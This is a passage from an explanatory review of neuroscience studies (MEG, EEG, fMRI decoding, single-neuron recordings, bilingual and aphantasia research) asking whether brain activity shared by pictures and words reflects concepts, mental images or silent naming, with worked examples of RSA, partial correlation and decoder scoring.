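Words lag behind pictures in four of the five experiments. Pictures lag behind words only in the fifth, where people had to name the pictures aloud. If silent naming were the main source of the match in the other four, pictures should have lagged there too. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they make silent naming less likely as a general explanation. They don't favour the concept over the image. Both explanations predict that words will be slower, because a reader has to recognise the word "dog" before thinking of an animal that barks or picturing one.

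### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can help where timing can't, because it compares how similar the brain activity is for different items. A snake is an animal like a dog, it looks like a rope, and its name rhymes with "cake". The brain activity for "snake" probably reflects the kind of thing a snake is if it is closest to the activity for "dog", how a snake looks if it is closest to "rope", and how the word sounds if it is closest to "cake".

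Researchers first measure how much the brain responses to each pair of items differ. They can use, for example, the angle between the two patterns of activity or how accurately a decoder tells them apart. Then they write down the differences each hypothesis predicts for the same pairs. In this invented example, 0 means alike and 1 means different.

| Pair | Sound of the name | Kind of thing | Looks | Difference in brain activity |
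|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake, dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| snake, rope | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| snake, cake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog, rope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| dog, cake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| rope, cake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The last step is to correlate the brain column with each of the other columns. If b is the difference in brain activity for a pair, m is the difference that the model predicts, and b̄ and m̄ are the averages over all pairs, the correlation is

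r = Σ(b − b̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(b − b̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²).

This gives 0.85 for the kind of thing, 0.34 for looks and −0.17 for sound. The brain activity in the example mainly follows the kind of thing and, to some extent, its looks. Six pairs would be far too few in practice, but 16 items already make 120 pairs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can separate category from appearance only if some items are alike in one but not the other. A dog and a wolf are alike in both, so comparing them can't separate the two.

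### What the shared activity resembles

Dirani and Pylkkänen applied RSA to their experiment with 16 items. Their decoder was a small artificial neural network trained on the responses to words. Where it also worked on pictures, they fed it the picture recordings and took the values of its last hidden layer, ten numbers for each item. They then compared the differences between items in these values with five models.

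The first model used lists of features that people had given for each thing, such as "has wings". The second and third used ratings of how people experience the thing by sight and by hearing. The fourth used the frequency of the word. The fifth came from running the experiment's pictures through ResNet, an artificial network for recognising images.

The shared activity correlated with the semantic features at almost all times when there was a match, and with the visual ratings at roughly simultaneous times from 250 to 600 milliseconds. Dirani and Pylkkänen found no evidence that it correlated with the other three models. They concluded that the shared representations contain visual information but that recognising a picture doesn't necessarily activate its name.

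The conclusion about names doesn't follow, because frequency is a poor stand-in for a word's identity. If the log frequencies of "snake", "dog", "rope" and "cake" were 8, 10, 8 and 9, the frequency model would treat "snake" and "rope" as identical, though they sound nothing alike, and would separate "snake" from "cake", which rhyme. Even if the brain activity followed the sounds of the four names perfectly, it would correlate with the frequency model at only 0.11.

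The journal version, *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Contain Semantic and Visual Features* (2024), seems more cautious. Its title no longer includes "but Not Lexical", and its abstract mentions a model of spelling instead of frequency and reports no evidence that spelling explains the results. Spelling is a better test of word identity than frequency, since it at least distinguishes "snake" from "rope". But someone who silently names a picture presumably thinks of the word's sound, which spelling captures only in part.

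Dirani and Pylkkänen included ResNet to test whether the word "dog" simply reminded people of the dog they had seen earlier in the experiment. The lack of a correlation is some evidence against this. It doesn't exclude more general imagery, because readers who pictured a different dog could produce activity that fits the visual ratings without resembling the picture they had seen. The source of the visual information is also uncertain, because the ten values for each item came from recordings of people looking at pictures. Part of the visual signal may therefore have passed through the network without any counterpart in reading. Repeating the RSA on the responses to words would help settle this.

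The task creates another difficulty, because people pressed one button for animate things and another for inanimate things, whether they saw a picture or a word. A decoder that detected only this judgement would get two of the 16 items right on average, or 12.5%, which is twice the chance level of 6.25%. If the shared activity reflected only the judgement, the semantic features would probably still correlate with it, because animals have many features in common, and the visual ratings might too. None of the five models represents the judgement or the button press. Comparing only the animals with each other would show whether the shared activity reflected anything more specific.

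Training on pictures and testing on words didn't work in this experiment. Dirani and Pylkkänen think that networks trained on pictures relied on visual details that words don't evoke. Noisier responses to words could also produce this imbalance, as in van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's simulations. Nakajima, Tominaga and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding pictures and words with MEG signals*, found the same imbalance but had results from only one person. The failure in one direction is therefore weak evidence about what the responses to pictures and words share.

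Dirani and Pylkkänen acknowledge that co-activation could also explain their results. RSA can't rule this out, because activity that spreads from the word "dog" to an image of a dog will have the similarity structure of an image, whatever route it took.

### Things that belong together

Association can also connect different kinds of things, such as a dog and a leash. Kind and association often overlap. A toothbrush and toothpaste, for example, are found together and used for the same purpose. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, tried to separate the two. They asked hundreds of students to choose the best pair out of three objects. Different groups judged by appearance, by concept or by where the objects are found, and some groups saw pictures while others saw words. With a parrot, a chick and a tractor,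 the two birds match by concept, but the chick and the tractor match by location because both are found on farms.

Kim and colleagues compared these judgements with EEG from people who watched pictures of the same 190 objects. They used partial correlations, which remove whatever a model shares with its rivals. For a brain measure b, a model m and one rival n, the formula is

r(b, m without n) = (r_bm − r_bn × r_mn) / √((1 − r_bn²)(1 − r_mn²)).

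If the context model correlates with the brain activity at 0.3, the concept model at 0.5, and the two models with each other at 0.6, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The context model would then explain nothing beyond what the concept model explains.

The real results were close to this. In the picture-based judgements, appearance explained part of the EEG from 108 milliseconds, and concept explained part of it from 184 milliseconds in one set of recordings and 160 in the other. Context also correlated with the EEG when Kim and colleagues tested it alone, but once they removed what the other models explained, it contributed only slightly, and in only one set of recordings, from 384 milliseconds. This makes it less likely that conceptual information in EEG only reflects which things occur together, though people may think more about context when they see several objects at once.

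In one set of recordings, a new picture appeared every 100 milliseconds while the volunteers watched for a colour change in the middle of the screen. They could hardly have named each picture deliberately at that speed, but concept explained part of the response. The names might have come to mind automatically, though, and Kim and colleagues had no model of how the names sound. They also recorded no EEG from people reading, so they can't show whether words produce the same activity.

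The students' judgements of how objects look, based on words alone, also predicted the EEG responses to pictures, from about 120 milliseconds. Students who read "airplane" could therefore recall how airplanes look, and some may have pictured one. But they were following instructions to think about size, colour and shape, which ordinary readers have no particular reason to do.

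## What do fMRI decoders and single-neuron recordings track?

fMRI is too slow to show whether a picture's name comes to mind before its meaning, but it can show where in the brain pictures and words produce similar activity. This could help with the referent problem. A match found only in areas that control speech would favour the word, and one found only in areas that respond to the look of objects would favour the image. Unfortunately, most experiments find matches in several areas at once, and researchers disagree about what those areas do.

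### Things to hold and things to enter

The decoder that Shinkareva and colleagues used to tell tools from dwellings, in both pictures and words, could have relied on size alone. Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010), in *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, point to other attributes it could have used. Eleven people read 60 nouns, such as "hammer", "igloo" and "carrot", six times each while thinking about each thing's properties. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for a few patterns underlying the responses of many voxels. Three of the patterns seemed to concern meaning, and the researchers labelled them manipulation, shelter and eating. The areas linked to manipulation are also active when people pretend to use a tool.

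Tools and dwellings differ strongly in both manipulation and shelter. A decoder that tracked only whether people hold a thing or go inside it would correctly label a hammer and a hut, whether shown as pictures or words.

More recent experiments use categories that are harder to separate. Animals and tools can most strongly activate different large areas of the brain, so a decoder may not need finer detail to tell them apart. *Evidence for similar patterns of neural activity* (2017) avoids this problem by using categories of natural scenes, which activate the same local areas. A decoder still transferred between phrases and photographs in the occipitotemporal, parietal and frontal cortex. The paper calls this strong evidence of a common semantic code. It is better evidence than similar results with tools and dwellings, but someone who reads a phrase about a beach may also picture one, so the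 decoder could be tracking a mental image.

Kaplan and colleagues describe how Man and colleagues trained a decoder on brain activity recorded while volunteers heard the sounds of six objects, then tested it on activity recorded while they watched silent videos of the same objects. The decoder worked in both directions, from sounds to videos and from videos to sounds, in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. The volunteers neither read nor heard the objects' names, although they could easily have thought of them.

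### The same area can treat words and pictures differently

A brain area may distinguish animals from tools in both pictures and words, yet respond differently to pictures than to words. Devereux, Clarke and colleagues (2013) looked for such areas in *Representational Similarity Analysis Reveals Commonalities and Differences in the Semantic Processing of Words and Objects*. Fourteen people saw the names and pictures of 60 things from six categories, including insects, clothing and vehicles. They saw all the words first so that they would be less likely to picture the objects while reading. They said each item's category aloud.

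Devereux and colleagues used RSA to compare words directly with pictures, rather than with a model. They measured the differences in brain activity between all 1,770 pairs of items, and correlated the differences for words with those for pictures. In the left intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain, the correlation was 0.21 and statistically significant. In the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, it was only 0.08 and not significant, yet this area clearly distinguished the six categories for both words and pictures.

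These results are compatible. If the differences between words and the differences between pictures each correlate with category at 0.3, and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Devereux and colleagues suggest that when people see pictures, the temporal area helps them understand how the objects move, and when they read, it connects words to their meanings.

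The match in the intraparietal sulcus is also hard to interpret, because people said "animal" both when they saw a dog and when they read "dog". The areas that control the mouth and tongue had much the same patterns for words and pictures, which Devereux and colleagues attribute to the spoken answer. They don't think speech explains the match in the intraparietal sulcus, because the pattern there for words didn't resemble the pattern in these motor areas for pictures. This is a reasonable argument that the movements of speech don't explain the match, but people must choose the word "animal" before they say it, and that choice could produce a different pattern from the movements. Devereux and colleagues also cite evidence that the intraparietal area helps people retrieve whatever information a task requires, and the task here was the same for words and pictures.

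### Do readers picture things without being asked?

Anderson, Bruni and colleagues (2015), in *Reading visually embodied meaning from the brain*, looked for imagery in Just and colleagues' recordings of people reading nouns. They built one model of each thing from online photographs and another from the words that tend to appear near its name in large collections of text. The photographs showed things from many angles, sometimes partly hidden or in the background, so the photograph-based model captured how a bear, for example, generally looks rather than one particular picture of it.

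In visual areas that respond to whole objects, the similarities between brain responses fitted the photograph model best. In parietal, lateral temporal and frontal areas, they fitted the text model better. The researchers could also use the photograph model to label categories of things with 80% accuracy. The original experiment used only words, so participants couldn't have been remembering pictures from earlier in the session.

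This is some of the best evidence that reading a noun can produce visual activity specific enough to match with pictures. But the volunteers read words such as "bear" for three seconds while thinking about the object's properties, which people don't do in ordinary reading. They had also listed those properties beforehand, and for many objects the obvious ones are visual. The visual activity could be a side effect, and Anderson and colleagues don't claim that people needed it to understand the word.

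### One decoder for photographs and captions

All these decoders learned from one kind of stimulus at a time. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, trained a single decoder on both photographs and captions. Over at least ten sessions, each of their six volunteers saw more than 8,000 stimuli, a randomly ordered mix of photographs of everyday scenes and short captions of such photographs. The researchers call the decoder modality-agnostic because it receives no label indicating whether the person was looking at a photograph or reading.

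The decoder doesn't choose from a list of categories. An artificial neural network first turns every photograph or caption into a long list of numbers, called features, so that scenes with similar content get similar lists. The decoder then learns to predict the features fᵢ of each stimulus from the brain activity bᵢ that it produced. It uses ridge regression, which chooses a table of weights W that makes

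Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − Wbᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, so that the decoder doesn't fit the noise in thousands of voxels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test the decoder, the researchers compare its predicted features f with the features g of each candidate scene by computing the cosine similarity

cos(f, g) = Σ fₖgₖ / √(Σ fₖ² × Σ gₖ²).

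With just two features, the decoder might predict (3, 1) while someone looks at a train. If the train's real features are (2, 1) and a giraffe's are (1, 3), the prediction's similarity is 0.99 to the train and 0.60 to the giraffe, so the decoder gets this comparison right. The decoder's score, called pairwise accuracy, is the percentage of such comparisons it gets right. Guessing would give 50%.

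The decoder trained on both kinds of stimulus scored 82% on average. The score is the share of the other candidates that fit the brain activity less well than the correct scene did. With 70 candidates, a score of 82% means that about 12 of the 69 others still fit better, so it is not the percentage of trials in which the decoder picked the right scene.

The table shows the average scores for each kind of training. The two cross-decoding scores, 73% and 68%, come directly from the article. The others are calculated from the averages and differences it reports.

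| Decoder trained on | Tested on photographs | Tested on captions |
|---|---|---|
| photographs | about 88% | 68% |
| captions | 73% | about 72% |
| both | about 88% | about 75% |

Adding photographs to the training data improved the decoding of captions, but adding captions made no significant difference to the decoding of photographs. A decoder trained on captions could also decode photographs, and one trained on photographs could decode captions, though training on captions worked better. Nikolaus and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues found the same imbalance with films and audiobooks. Strangely, the decoder trained on captions did at least as well on photographs as on new captions. This is probably because photographs produce a clearer signal, as van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's simulations suggest.

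The decoder's mistakes often look sensible. It mistook horses for zebras, a footballer for a tennis player and a dog for cats of similar colours, though it also mistook a teddy bear for pizza. These errors are weak evidence that the decoder tracks concepts rather than names, even though "horse" and "zebra" sound nothing alike. Its features describe the content of scenes and contain little about how words sound, so even if people silently named everything they saw, it would have little basis for confusing similar-sounding words such as "horse" and "house".

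### What joint training can and can't show

Recall the imaginary brain in which a drawn circle raises the voltage at sensor 1 and the printed word "circle" raises it at sensor 2. A decoder trained on both drawings and words can simply add up the two sensors,

s = x₁ + x₂,

and will then label drawings and words correctly, although they have nothing in common. Success on both kinds of stimulus after joint training therefore doesn't show that the brain has a shared code.

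Nikolaus and colleagues recognised this problem. They mapped the shared activity in small patches of cortex, on average about 9 millimetres in radius, and counted a patch only if it passed four tests. The joint decoder had to work on photographs and on captions, a decoder trained on photographs had to work on captions, and a decoder trained on captions had to work on photographs. Patches in much of the cortex passed, especially on the left, with the strongest results where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The map includes almost all the areas that earlier experiments had proposed. The front of the temporal lobe, the main centre for concepts according to one theory, was not among the strongest areas, but standard fMRI picks up only a weak signal there.

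One reviewer of the article questioned why the joint decoder should need shared information. Suppose its target features come from a language model that has processed the captions. A decoder trained only on responses to photographs must then use information in those responses that is also in the captions. A decoder that also learns from people reading the captions can use activity specific to reading, so training on both makes it easier to succeed without a shared code.

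In their published reply, Nikolaus and colleagues argue that photographs wouldn't have improved the decoding of captions if the decoder used only activity specific to reading. This argument is good but limited, because cross-decoding had already shown that photographs and captions share some information, and the improvement doesn't show how much of the joint decoder's accuracy depends on that shared information. The reviewer was still unconvinced after the article was revised.

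A second reviewer objected that imagery and inner speech could make the signals match without any abstract representation. The researchers agreed that they couldn't rule this out. They had originally called the shared brain activity "modality-agnostic" too, but changed this to "modality-invariant", meaning only that activity for photographs and captions overlaps considerably.

For one volunteer, they also moved each recording to the wrong part of the experiment, so that the stimuli no longer matched the brain activity, and repeated the analysis. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 50%, so the decoder's success is unlikely to come from the order or timing of the stimuli.

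### The matching task

The volunteers had to press a button whenever a stimulus matched the one before it. When a photograph followed a caption, they had to decide whether the caption described the photograph. About one stimulus in ten was a match. Like the questions in the MEG experiment by Bezsudnova and colleagues, the task encouraged people to picture captions and to put photographs into words, especially since they never knew whether a caption or a photograph would come next.

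One reviewer praised this task because it "forces the participants to activate modality-agnostic representations". Nikolaus and colleagues list it among the limitations because it may have encouraged imagery and inner speech. They leave open whether the shared activity would be as widespread if people simply read captions or looked at photographs. The task is an advantage for anyone who wants a good decoder, but a serious weakness for the referent problem.

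The choice of test stimuli makes this worse. Most training scenes appeared only once, and only 153 to 211 per volunteer appeared both as a photograph and as a caption. But the 70 test scenes appeared in both forms, about 26 times each, scattered through the experiment. A volunteer who read a test caption in a later session had already seen the matching photograph many times and could have remembered it. Showing each volunteer half of the test scenes only as photographs and the other half only as captions would have prevented this.

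### Imagined scenes

Before the first session, each volunteer chose three captions that they found easy to picture and memorised a number for each. None of these captions appeared in the main experiment. In the scanner, the volunteers saw one of the numbers and then imagined the scene its caption described for ten seconds while looking at an empty grey box.

The joint decoder, which had never been trained on imagined scenes, reached 84% when the only candidates were the three imagined scenes. When the 70 test scenes were added as candidates, it reached 72%, so about 20 of the 72 competitors fitted better than the correct scene. Nikolaus and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a step that rescaled the predictions for the three scenes and exaggerated the differences between them. The 72% is the more useful figure, but both figures rest on a very small sample of three scenes per person.

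The most informative comparison for telling a shared concept from a shared image is between the decoder trained only on photographs and the one trained only on captions. On imagined scenes, the photograph decoder scored 69% and the caption decoder 70%. For scenes that people actually saw, training on photographs gave an advantage of about 15 percentage points. If imagining a scene were mainly a weaker form of seeing it, one would expect training on photographs to help much more with imagined scenes than it did.

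This result fits Nikolaus and colleagues' prediction that imagery would be at least as conceptual as it is sensory. They also found that the areas where they could decode imagined scenes overlapped more with the areas of shared activity than with the areas where decoding worked for photographs alone (correlations of 0.41 and 0.28 on the left side of the brain).

But mental imagery or silent speech could explain the same scores. If people pictured what the captions described as they read them, the decoder trained on captions learned partly from mental images and should also work on imagined scenes. The volunteers also knew each scene only from its caption, so when they saw a number such as 2 and had to remember what it stood for, they may well have repeated the caption silently. A more informative test would have people memorise photographs without captions, then imagine them while repeating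 an irrelevant word.

### Decoders that write sentences

Some decoders produce whole sentences by testing a language model's suggestions against brain recordings. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) scanned three people for about 16 hours each while they listened to stories. They first trained a model to predict the brain's response to any stretch of text. To decode a new recording, they used a language model to suggest many ways the text could continue, predicted the brain response to each, and kept the suggestions whose predicted responses best fit the recording.

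When a speaker in one story said that she didn't have her driver's license yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not even started to learn to drive. The meaning is close, but almost none of the words are the same. If two sentences lead to nearly identical predictions of brain activity, the recording can't be used to tell them apart, and the decoder favors the wording that is more likely under the language model. Tang and colleagues found that text generated without brain data did worse than their decoder's output. This confirms that the recordings contribute something, but doesn't show whether they contribute words or meanings. The decoder also produced partly accurate descriptions when people watched silent films.

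Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, designed a decoder for brain activity recorded while people watched silent video clips. It predicts the features that a language model assigns to a clip's caption, much as Nikolaus and colleagues' decoder does. A second language model then repeatedly revises one candidate description, replacing words and keeping the changes that bring the description's features closer to the predicted ones. The method also worked, though less accurately, when people recalled the clips.

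Horikawa's most relevant control left out the brain's language network, the areas most involved in understanding and producing sentences, and the descriptions remained accurate. So the decoder didn't need activity from the areas where one would most expect to find a silent description of the clip. It could still have relied on the look of the clip, on concepts, or on both. The control doesn't rule out that the volunteers were silently naming things, since naming a dog may also affect activity in visual areas.

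*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why features computed from text can predict visual activity. In the study, 63 people arranged 100 photographs on a screen so that similar scenes were close together, and did the same with captions of those photographs. The average arrangements were very similar (correlation 0.78). Some overlap was present even in the first session, when each person had seen only the photographs or only the captions. The researchers then used the arrangements to predict fMRI patterns in eight other people, who had only looked at the photographs. At best, predictions from the photograph arrangements correlated with the brain patterns at 0.36, and predictions from the caption arrangements at 0.35.

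A caption evidently preserves most of what makes two scenes similar, so text features can predict activity in visual areas even if that activity has nothing to do with words. When Nikolaus and colleagues compared networks, their joint decoder scored 85.3% with features from GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, and 85.7% with features from the best network trained on several kinds of data. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports that language models also fit areas that respond consistently to a concept whether it is presented as a sentence, a cloud of related words or a picture. The kind of network that supplies the features therefore does not reliably indicate the kind of representation in the brain.

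### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

Single-neuron recordings avoid a major problem with fMRI, which is that each voxel adds up the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and some of these patients agree to join experiments. The electrodes often reach the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is important for memory.

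Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients. They first showed the patients about 94 pictures of people, places, animals and objects, and later several pictures of whatever had produced a response. Of 993 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. The best-known example responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a mask as Catwoman, and her printed name.

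Neurons that respond to both a person's face and their written name are now often called concept cells. Researchers can see this shared response without a decoder. The look of the stimulus can't explain it, and neither can a mixture of separate cells for faces and names if the electrode really has isolated one neuron. But the patient may have silently named the picture, since these neurons typically respond about 300 milliseconds after it appears, which is late enough to have thought of the name. A patient who reads "Halle Berry" could also picture her face.

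The number of pictures matters too. Suppose that someone knows 10,000 people and things and that a neuron responds to 50 of them, or one in 200. If it responds to Halle Berry, the probability that it will respond to none of the other 93 pictures, chosen at random, is

(1 − 1/200)⁹³ ≈ 0.63.

Most neurons of this kind would therefore seem to respond only to her. A neuron that is silent for 93 other pictures is certainly selective, but that is no reason to think it represents only one person.

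Some neurons respond to more than one thing, often things that are related. One neuron in the 2005 experiment responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston and, in a later session, also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. To create such associations, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid encoding of new memories by individual neurons in the human brain*, showed patients composite pictures of a person at a landmark. Some neurons that at first responded only to the person soon began to respond to the landmark on its own.

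This could be evidence that the neurons represent associations. If a few minutes of learning can make a neuron respond to a tower, its response to a printed name might also come from years of seeing the name and the face together. But the neuron could equally represent the person, whom the patient now thinks of when seeing the tower. Quian Quiroga considers the two readings compatible. He argues that groups of neurons for related concepts overlap, and that the brain stores the association through this overlap. To distinguish the two readings, researchers would need to know whether patients thought of the person on the trials where the neuron responded to the tower.

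A more recent experiment comes closer to distinguishing a neuron's response to a person from its response to the person's name. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), Dijksterhuis and colleagues had patients read short texts about two characters, followed by a sentence with "he" or "she". Neurons that responded to one of the characters became active again when the pronoun referred to that character. The word "he" is the same for every man, so its spelling and sound can't explain why a neuron responds to it in one text and not in another. But the patients may still have silently replaced the pronoun with the name, or pictured the character.

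Even if these neurons respond to concepts, the concepts are probably not stored there. People with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides have great difficulty forming new memories but can usually still recognise a dog and understand the word "dog".

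## Which stimuli and which people pull word, concept and image apart?

To separate the word, the concept and the image, researchers can change one and keep the other two as constant as possible. Translating "horse" into Dutch, for example, changes the word but not the animal or what it looks like. Researchers can also compare people. Someone blind from birth can know what a cloud is without ever having seen one, and someone with brain damage may recognise a horse but be unable to name it. None of these comparisons separates the three perfectly. The most common one, between languages, is weakened by bilingual people's ability to translate in their heads.

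### Hearing "horse" and hearing "paard"

The decoder that Buchweitz and colleagues trained on Portuguese words could also identify their English translations. Correia, Jansma and colleagues tried something similar with speech in *EEG decoding of spoken words in bilingual listeners* (2015). Sixteen Dutch people with very good English heard three women say the words for bull, duck, horse and shark, in alternating blocks of Dutch and English. They pressed a button when they heard a word for something other than an animal, such as "bike", and the researchers left those trials out. The researchers trained a decoder to tell two of the animals apart in one language and tested it on the same two in the other.

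Accuracy peaked at 53.7% within one language but reached only 51.1% across languages, between 550 and 600 milliseconds after the word began. In a test with the maximum of 96 trials, 51.1% is about 49 correct answers, compared with 48 from guessing. This very small difference was statistically significant when averaged over many tests. The group's earlier fMRI experiment, *Brain-based translation*, is better evidence that translations share something.

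All the words named animals, so the decoder couldn't tell them apart by detecting living things in general. But it could identify all four from two coarse attributes: whether the animal lives in water (duck and shark) and whether it is dangerous (bull and shark).

Accidental similarities in sound are another possibility. Correia's group chose translations with no sounds in common, using a measure that counts the sound changes needed to turn one word into the other. This measure counts a change from "t" to "d" the same as a change from "t" to "sh", although "t" and "d" sound much more alike. The brain also seems to process the sounds of two languages in much the same way. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* reports recordings from eight Spanish–English bilinguals, in whom responses to speech sounds were correlated between the languages at 64 of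 67 electrodes. So a slight resemblance between a Dutch word and its English translation might be enough to produce the 51%.

### Could people be translating silently?

A Dutch speaker who hears "horse" may think "paard". The decoder could then transfer between languages by tracking the Dutch word, the same problem that arises when people silently name pictures.

Correia and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the languages in separate blocks and using common words that people learn early. That probably discourages deliberate translation, but it may not stop the other language from coming to mind automatically, as it did when Von Holzen and Mani's volunteers looked at pictures. In *Neural Evidence of Language Membership Control in Bilingual Word Recognition*, Hsieh, Jeong and colleagues (2021) asked Chinese speakers who had learned Japanese to decide whether strings of characters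 were Japanese words. They responded more slowly when the word had the same characters and meaning in Chinese, which suggests that the Chinese word interfered even though the task was only about Japanese.

Timing doesn't help much either. In earlier research that Correia's group cites, the direction of a deliberate translation affected the EEG about 400 milliseconds after a written word appeared, so a match at 550 milliseconds could come after that effect.

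Sign language offers a less direct test. In *Sign and Speech Share Partially Overlapping Conceptual Representations*, Evans, Price and colleagues (2019) scanned 17 hearing people who had grown up with deaf parents and knew both English and British Sign Language. The participants saw signs and heard words for nine items (fruits, animals and forms of transport). In one area towards the back of the left temporal lobe, signs and spoken words from the same category produced similar activity. Activity in this area also distinguished individual items within each language, but the researchers found no match between individual signs and their spoken equivalents.

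If the volunteers had silently translated the sign for an apple into the word "apple", the individual items should have matched too. The result therefore counts against silent translation, at least in this area. But it only modestly supports a shared concept, because the volunteers had to press a button whenever an item was *not* a fruit, an animal or a form of transport. This task required them to think about categories whether the item was signed or spoken.

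The best way to exclude silent translation is to test people who don't know each other's language. Zinszer, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Structural Alignment of Neural Representational Spaces Enables Translation*, compared groups of Chinese and English speakers using only the similarities among each group's brain responses. If English speakers' responses to "dog" and "wolf" are similar to each other and both differ greatly from the response to "hammer", Chinese speakers' responses to the translations should show the same pattern. Seven words can be paired with their translations in 5,040 ways, and the researcher looks for the pairing that makes the two groups' patterns agree best.

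One person's association between "dog" and its Chinese translation can't explain a successful pairing of this kind. But dogs look like wolves to speakers of both languages, so the arrangement could still come from mental images.

### Abstract words in English and Mandarin

Abstract words should make imagery less of a problem, since concepts such as ethics are hard to picture. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* (Vargas and Just, 2022) used 28 abstract words, including "gravity", "gossip", "faith" and "subtraction". It analysed fMRI data from nine native English speakers and seven native Mandarin speakers. Participants wrote down three properties of each concept beforehand, then thought about those properties in the scanner while looking at the word in their own language.

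The decoder learned from all the speakers of one language. For each word that someone read in the other language, it then ranked the 28 concepts from most to least likely. Its average rank accuracy was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the correct concept always came first. At 0.65, the correct concept came about tenth on average. When the decoder was trained and tested on different speakers of the same language, it scored 0.74 for English and 0.73 for Mandarin.

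The Mandarin speakers were all at an American university, so they presumably knew English and could have thought of the English words. But they were reading their own language and had little reason to translate. The match is also unlikely to come from how the words look in print, since *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?* found signs that the brain areas for written words are more separate for English and Chinese than for English and French.

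Some concepts transferred much better than others. Vargas and Just looked for a few patterns across the brain responses. One seemed to range from concepts that people think about mostly in words to concepts that also involve space and movement, and they list the six concepts at each end.

| | Six most verbal concepts | Six least verbal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | ethics, spirituality, faith, sacrilege, necessity, exoneration | heat, gravity, force, acceleration, happiness, sadness |
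| Between English speakers | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Between Mandarin speakers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Across the two languages | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The averages in the table are calculated from Vargas and Just's scores for each concept. The decoder did nearly as well with the verbal concepts as with the others within a language, but its accuracy on them was close to chance across languages.

We would expect this if much of the match between speakers of the same language came from words when they think about ethics or faith, and from something less verbal when they think about gravity and force. People can picture a falling apple when they think about gravity, so using abstract words doesn't completely remove imagery. Another possible explanation is that "spirituality" and its Mandarin translation may mean different things. The comparison also uses only six concepts at each end, and the decoders within and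 across languages used different sets of voxels.

For the word "equality", English speakers tended to think of social equality and Mandarin speakers of mathematical equality. The decoder still scored 0.67 on the word across languages, slightly above the average. Evidently, a pair of words can match quite well in this sort of test even when people have partly different concepts in mind.

### Naming a picture in Dutch and reading its name in French

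All these experiments compared one language with another, without pictures. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* (Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues, 2018) came closer to the circle case by changing both the language and the kind of stimulus. On different days, 22 people who spoke Dutch and French named pictures of ten things aloud, read the words for them, and listened to the words. The researchers used a different picture of each thing, such as a horse, for each language.

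Within each task, the decoder transferred between Dutch and French. For reading and listening, this result is only partly informative, because people pressed the same button for "horse" in both languages and much of the transfer came from areas that control movement. The harder test was to train the decoder on people naming pictures in one language and test it on the same people reading words in the other. This worked only in the left lingual gyrus, a visual area at the back of the brain. The decoder did not transfer between naming and listening, or between reading and listening.

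A shared concept or silent translation could explain the match between naming and reading, but the buttons, the letters and the look of a particular picture can't. Imagery also fits well, because the match was in a visual area, and Van de Putte's group suggest it as an explanation for their results in visual areas. But someone who pictures a horse on reading "cheval" should also picture one on hearing it, and spoken words showed no such match. None of the three explanations predicts this. Perhaps the responses to spoken words were too noisy.

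### People who have never seen

A match in a visual area doesn't necessarily come from a visual image. In an experiment reported in *Decoding Sound and Imagery Content in Early Visual Cortex*, blindfolded people heard birds, traffic or a talking crowd. Using only activity from early visual areas, a decoder identified the sound about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The sighted volunteers might have pictured the birds and the cars. But *Decoding sound content in the early visual cortex of aphantasic participants* reports that accuracy is even higher in people blind from birth, who can't have been picturing them in the ordinary sense.

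One reason may be that other parts of the brain send more connections to the visual cortex in people who have never seen. This limits what we can infer about sighted people from blind people. If a decoder transferred between felt objects and spoken names in blind volunteers, visual imagery wouldn't be necessary for that transfer, but transfer in sighted people could still come from imagery.

The choice of objects also matters, because blind people can form perceptual images of some objects, such as the feel of a cup or the bark of a dog. Clouds and rainbows would be better examples because people can't touch or hear them, but blind people know plenty about them from conversation. Researchers would have to compare one description with another, though, because they couldn't hand participants the objects.

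### People who report no mental pictures

People with aphantasia say they can form no mental images, or only very faint ones. Unlike blind people, they could take part in the circle experiment. If the imagery explanation is right, there should be little or no match for them.

The most relevant evidence comes from patterns instead of words. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people while they looked at patches of coloured stripes or tried to imagine them. The researchers could decode which pattern people were trying to imagine from activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), equally well in people with and without aphantasia. But decoding transferred between imagined and seen patterns only in people with ordinary imagery.

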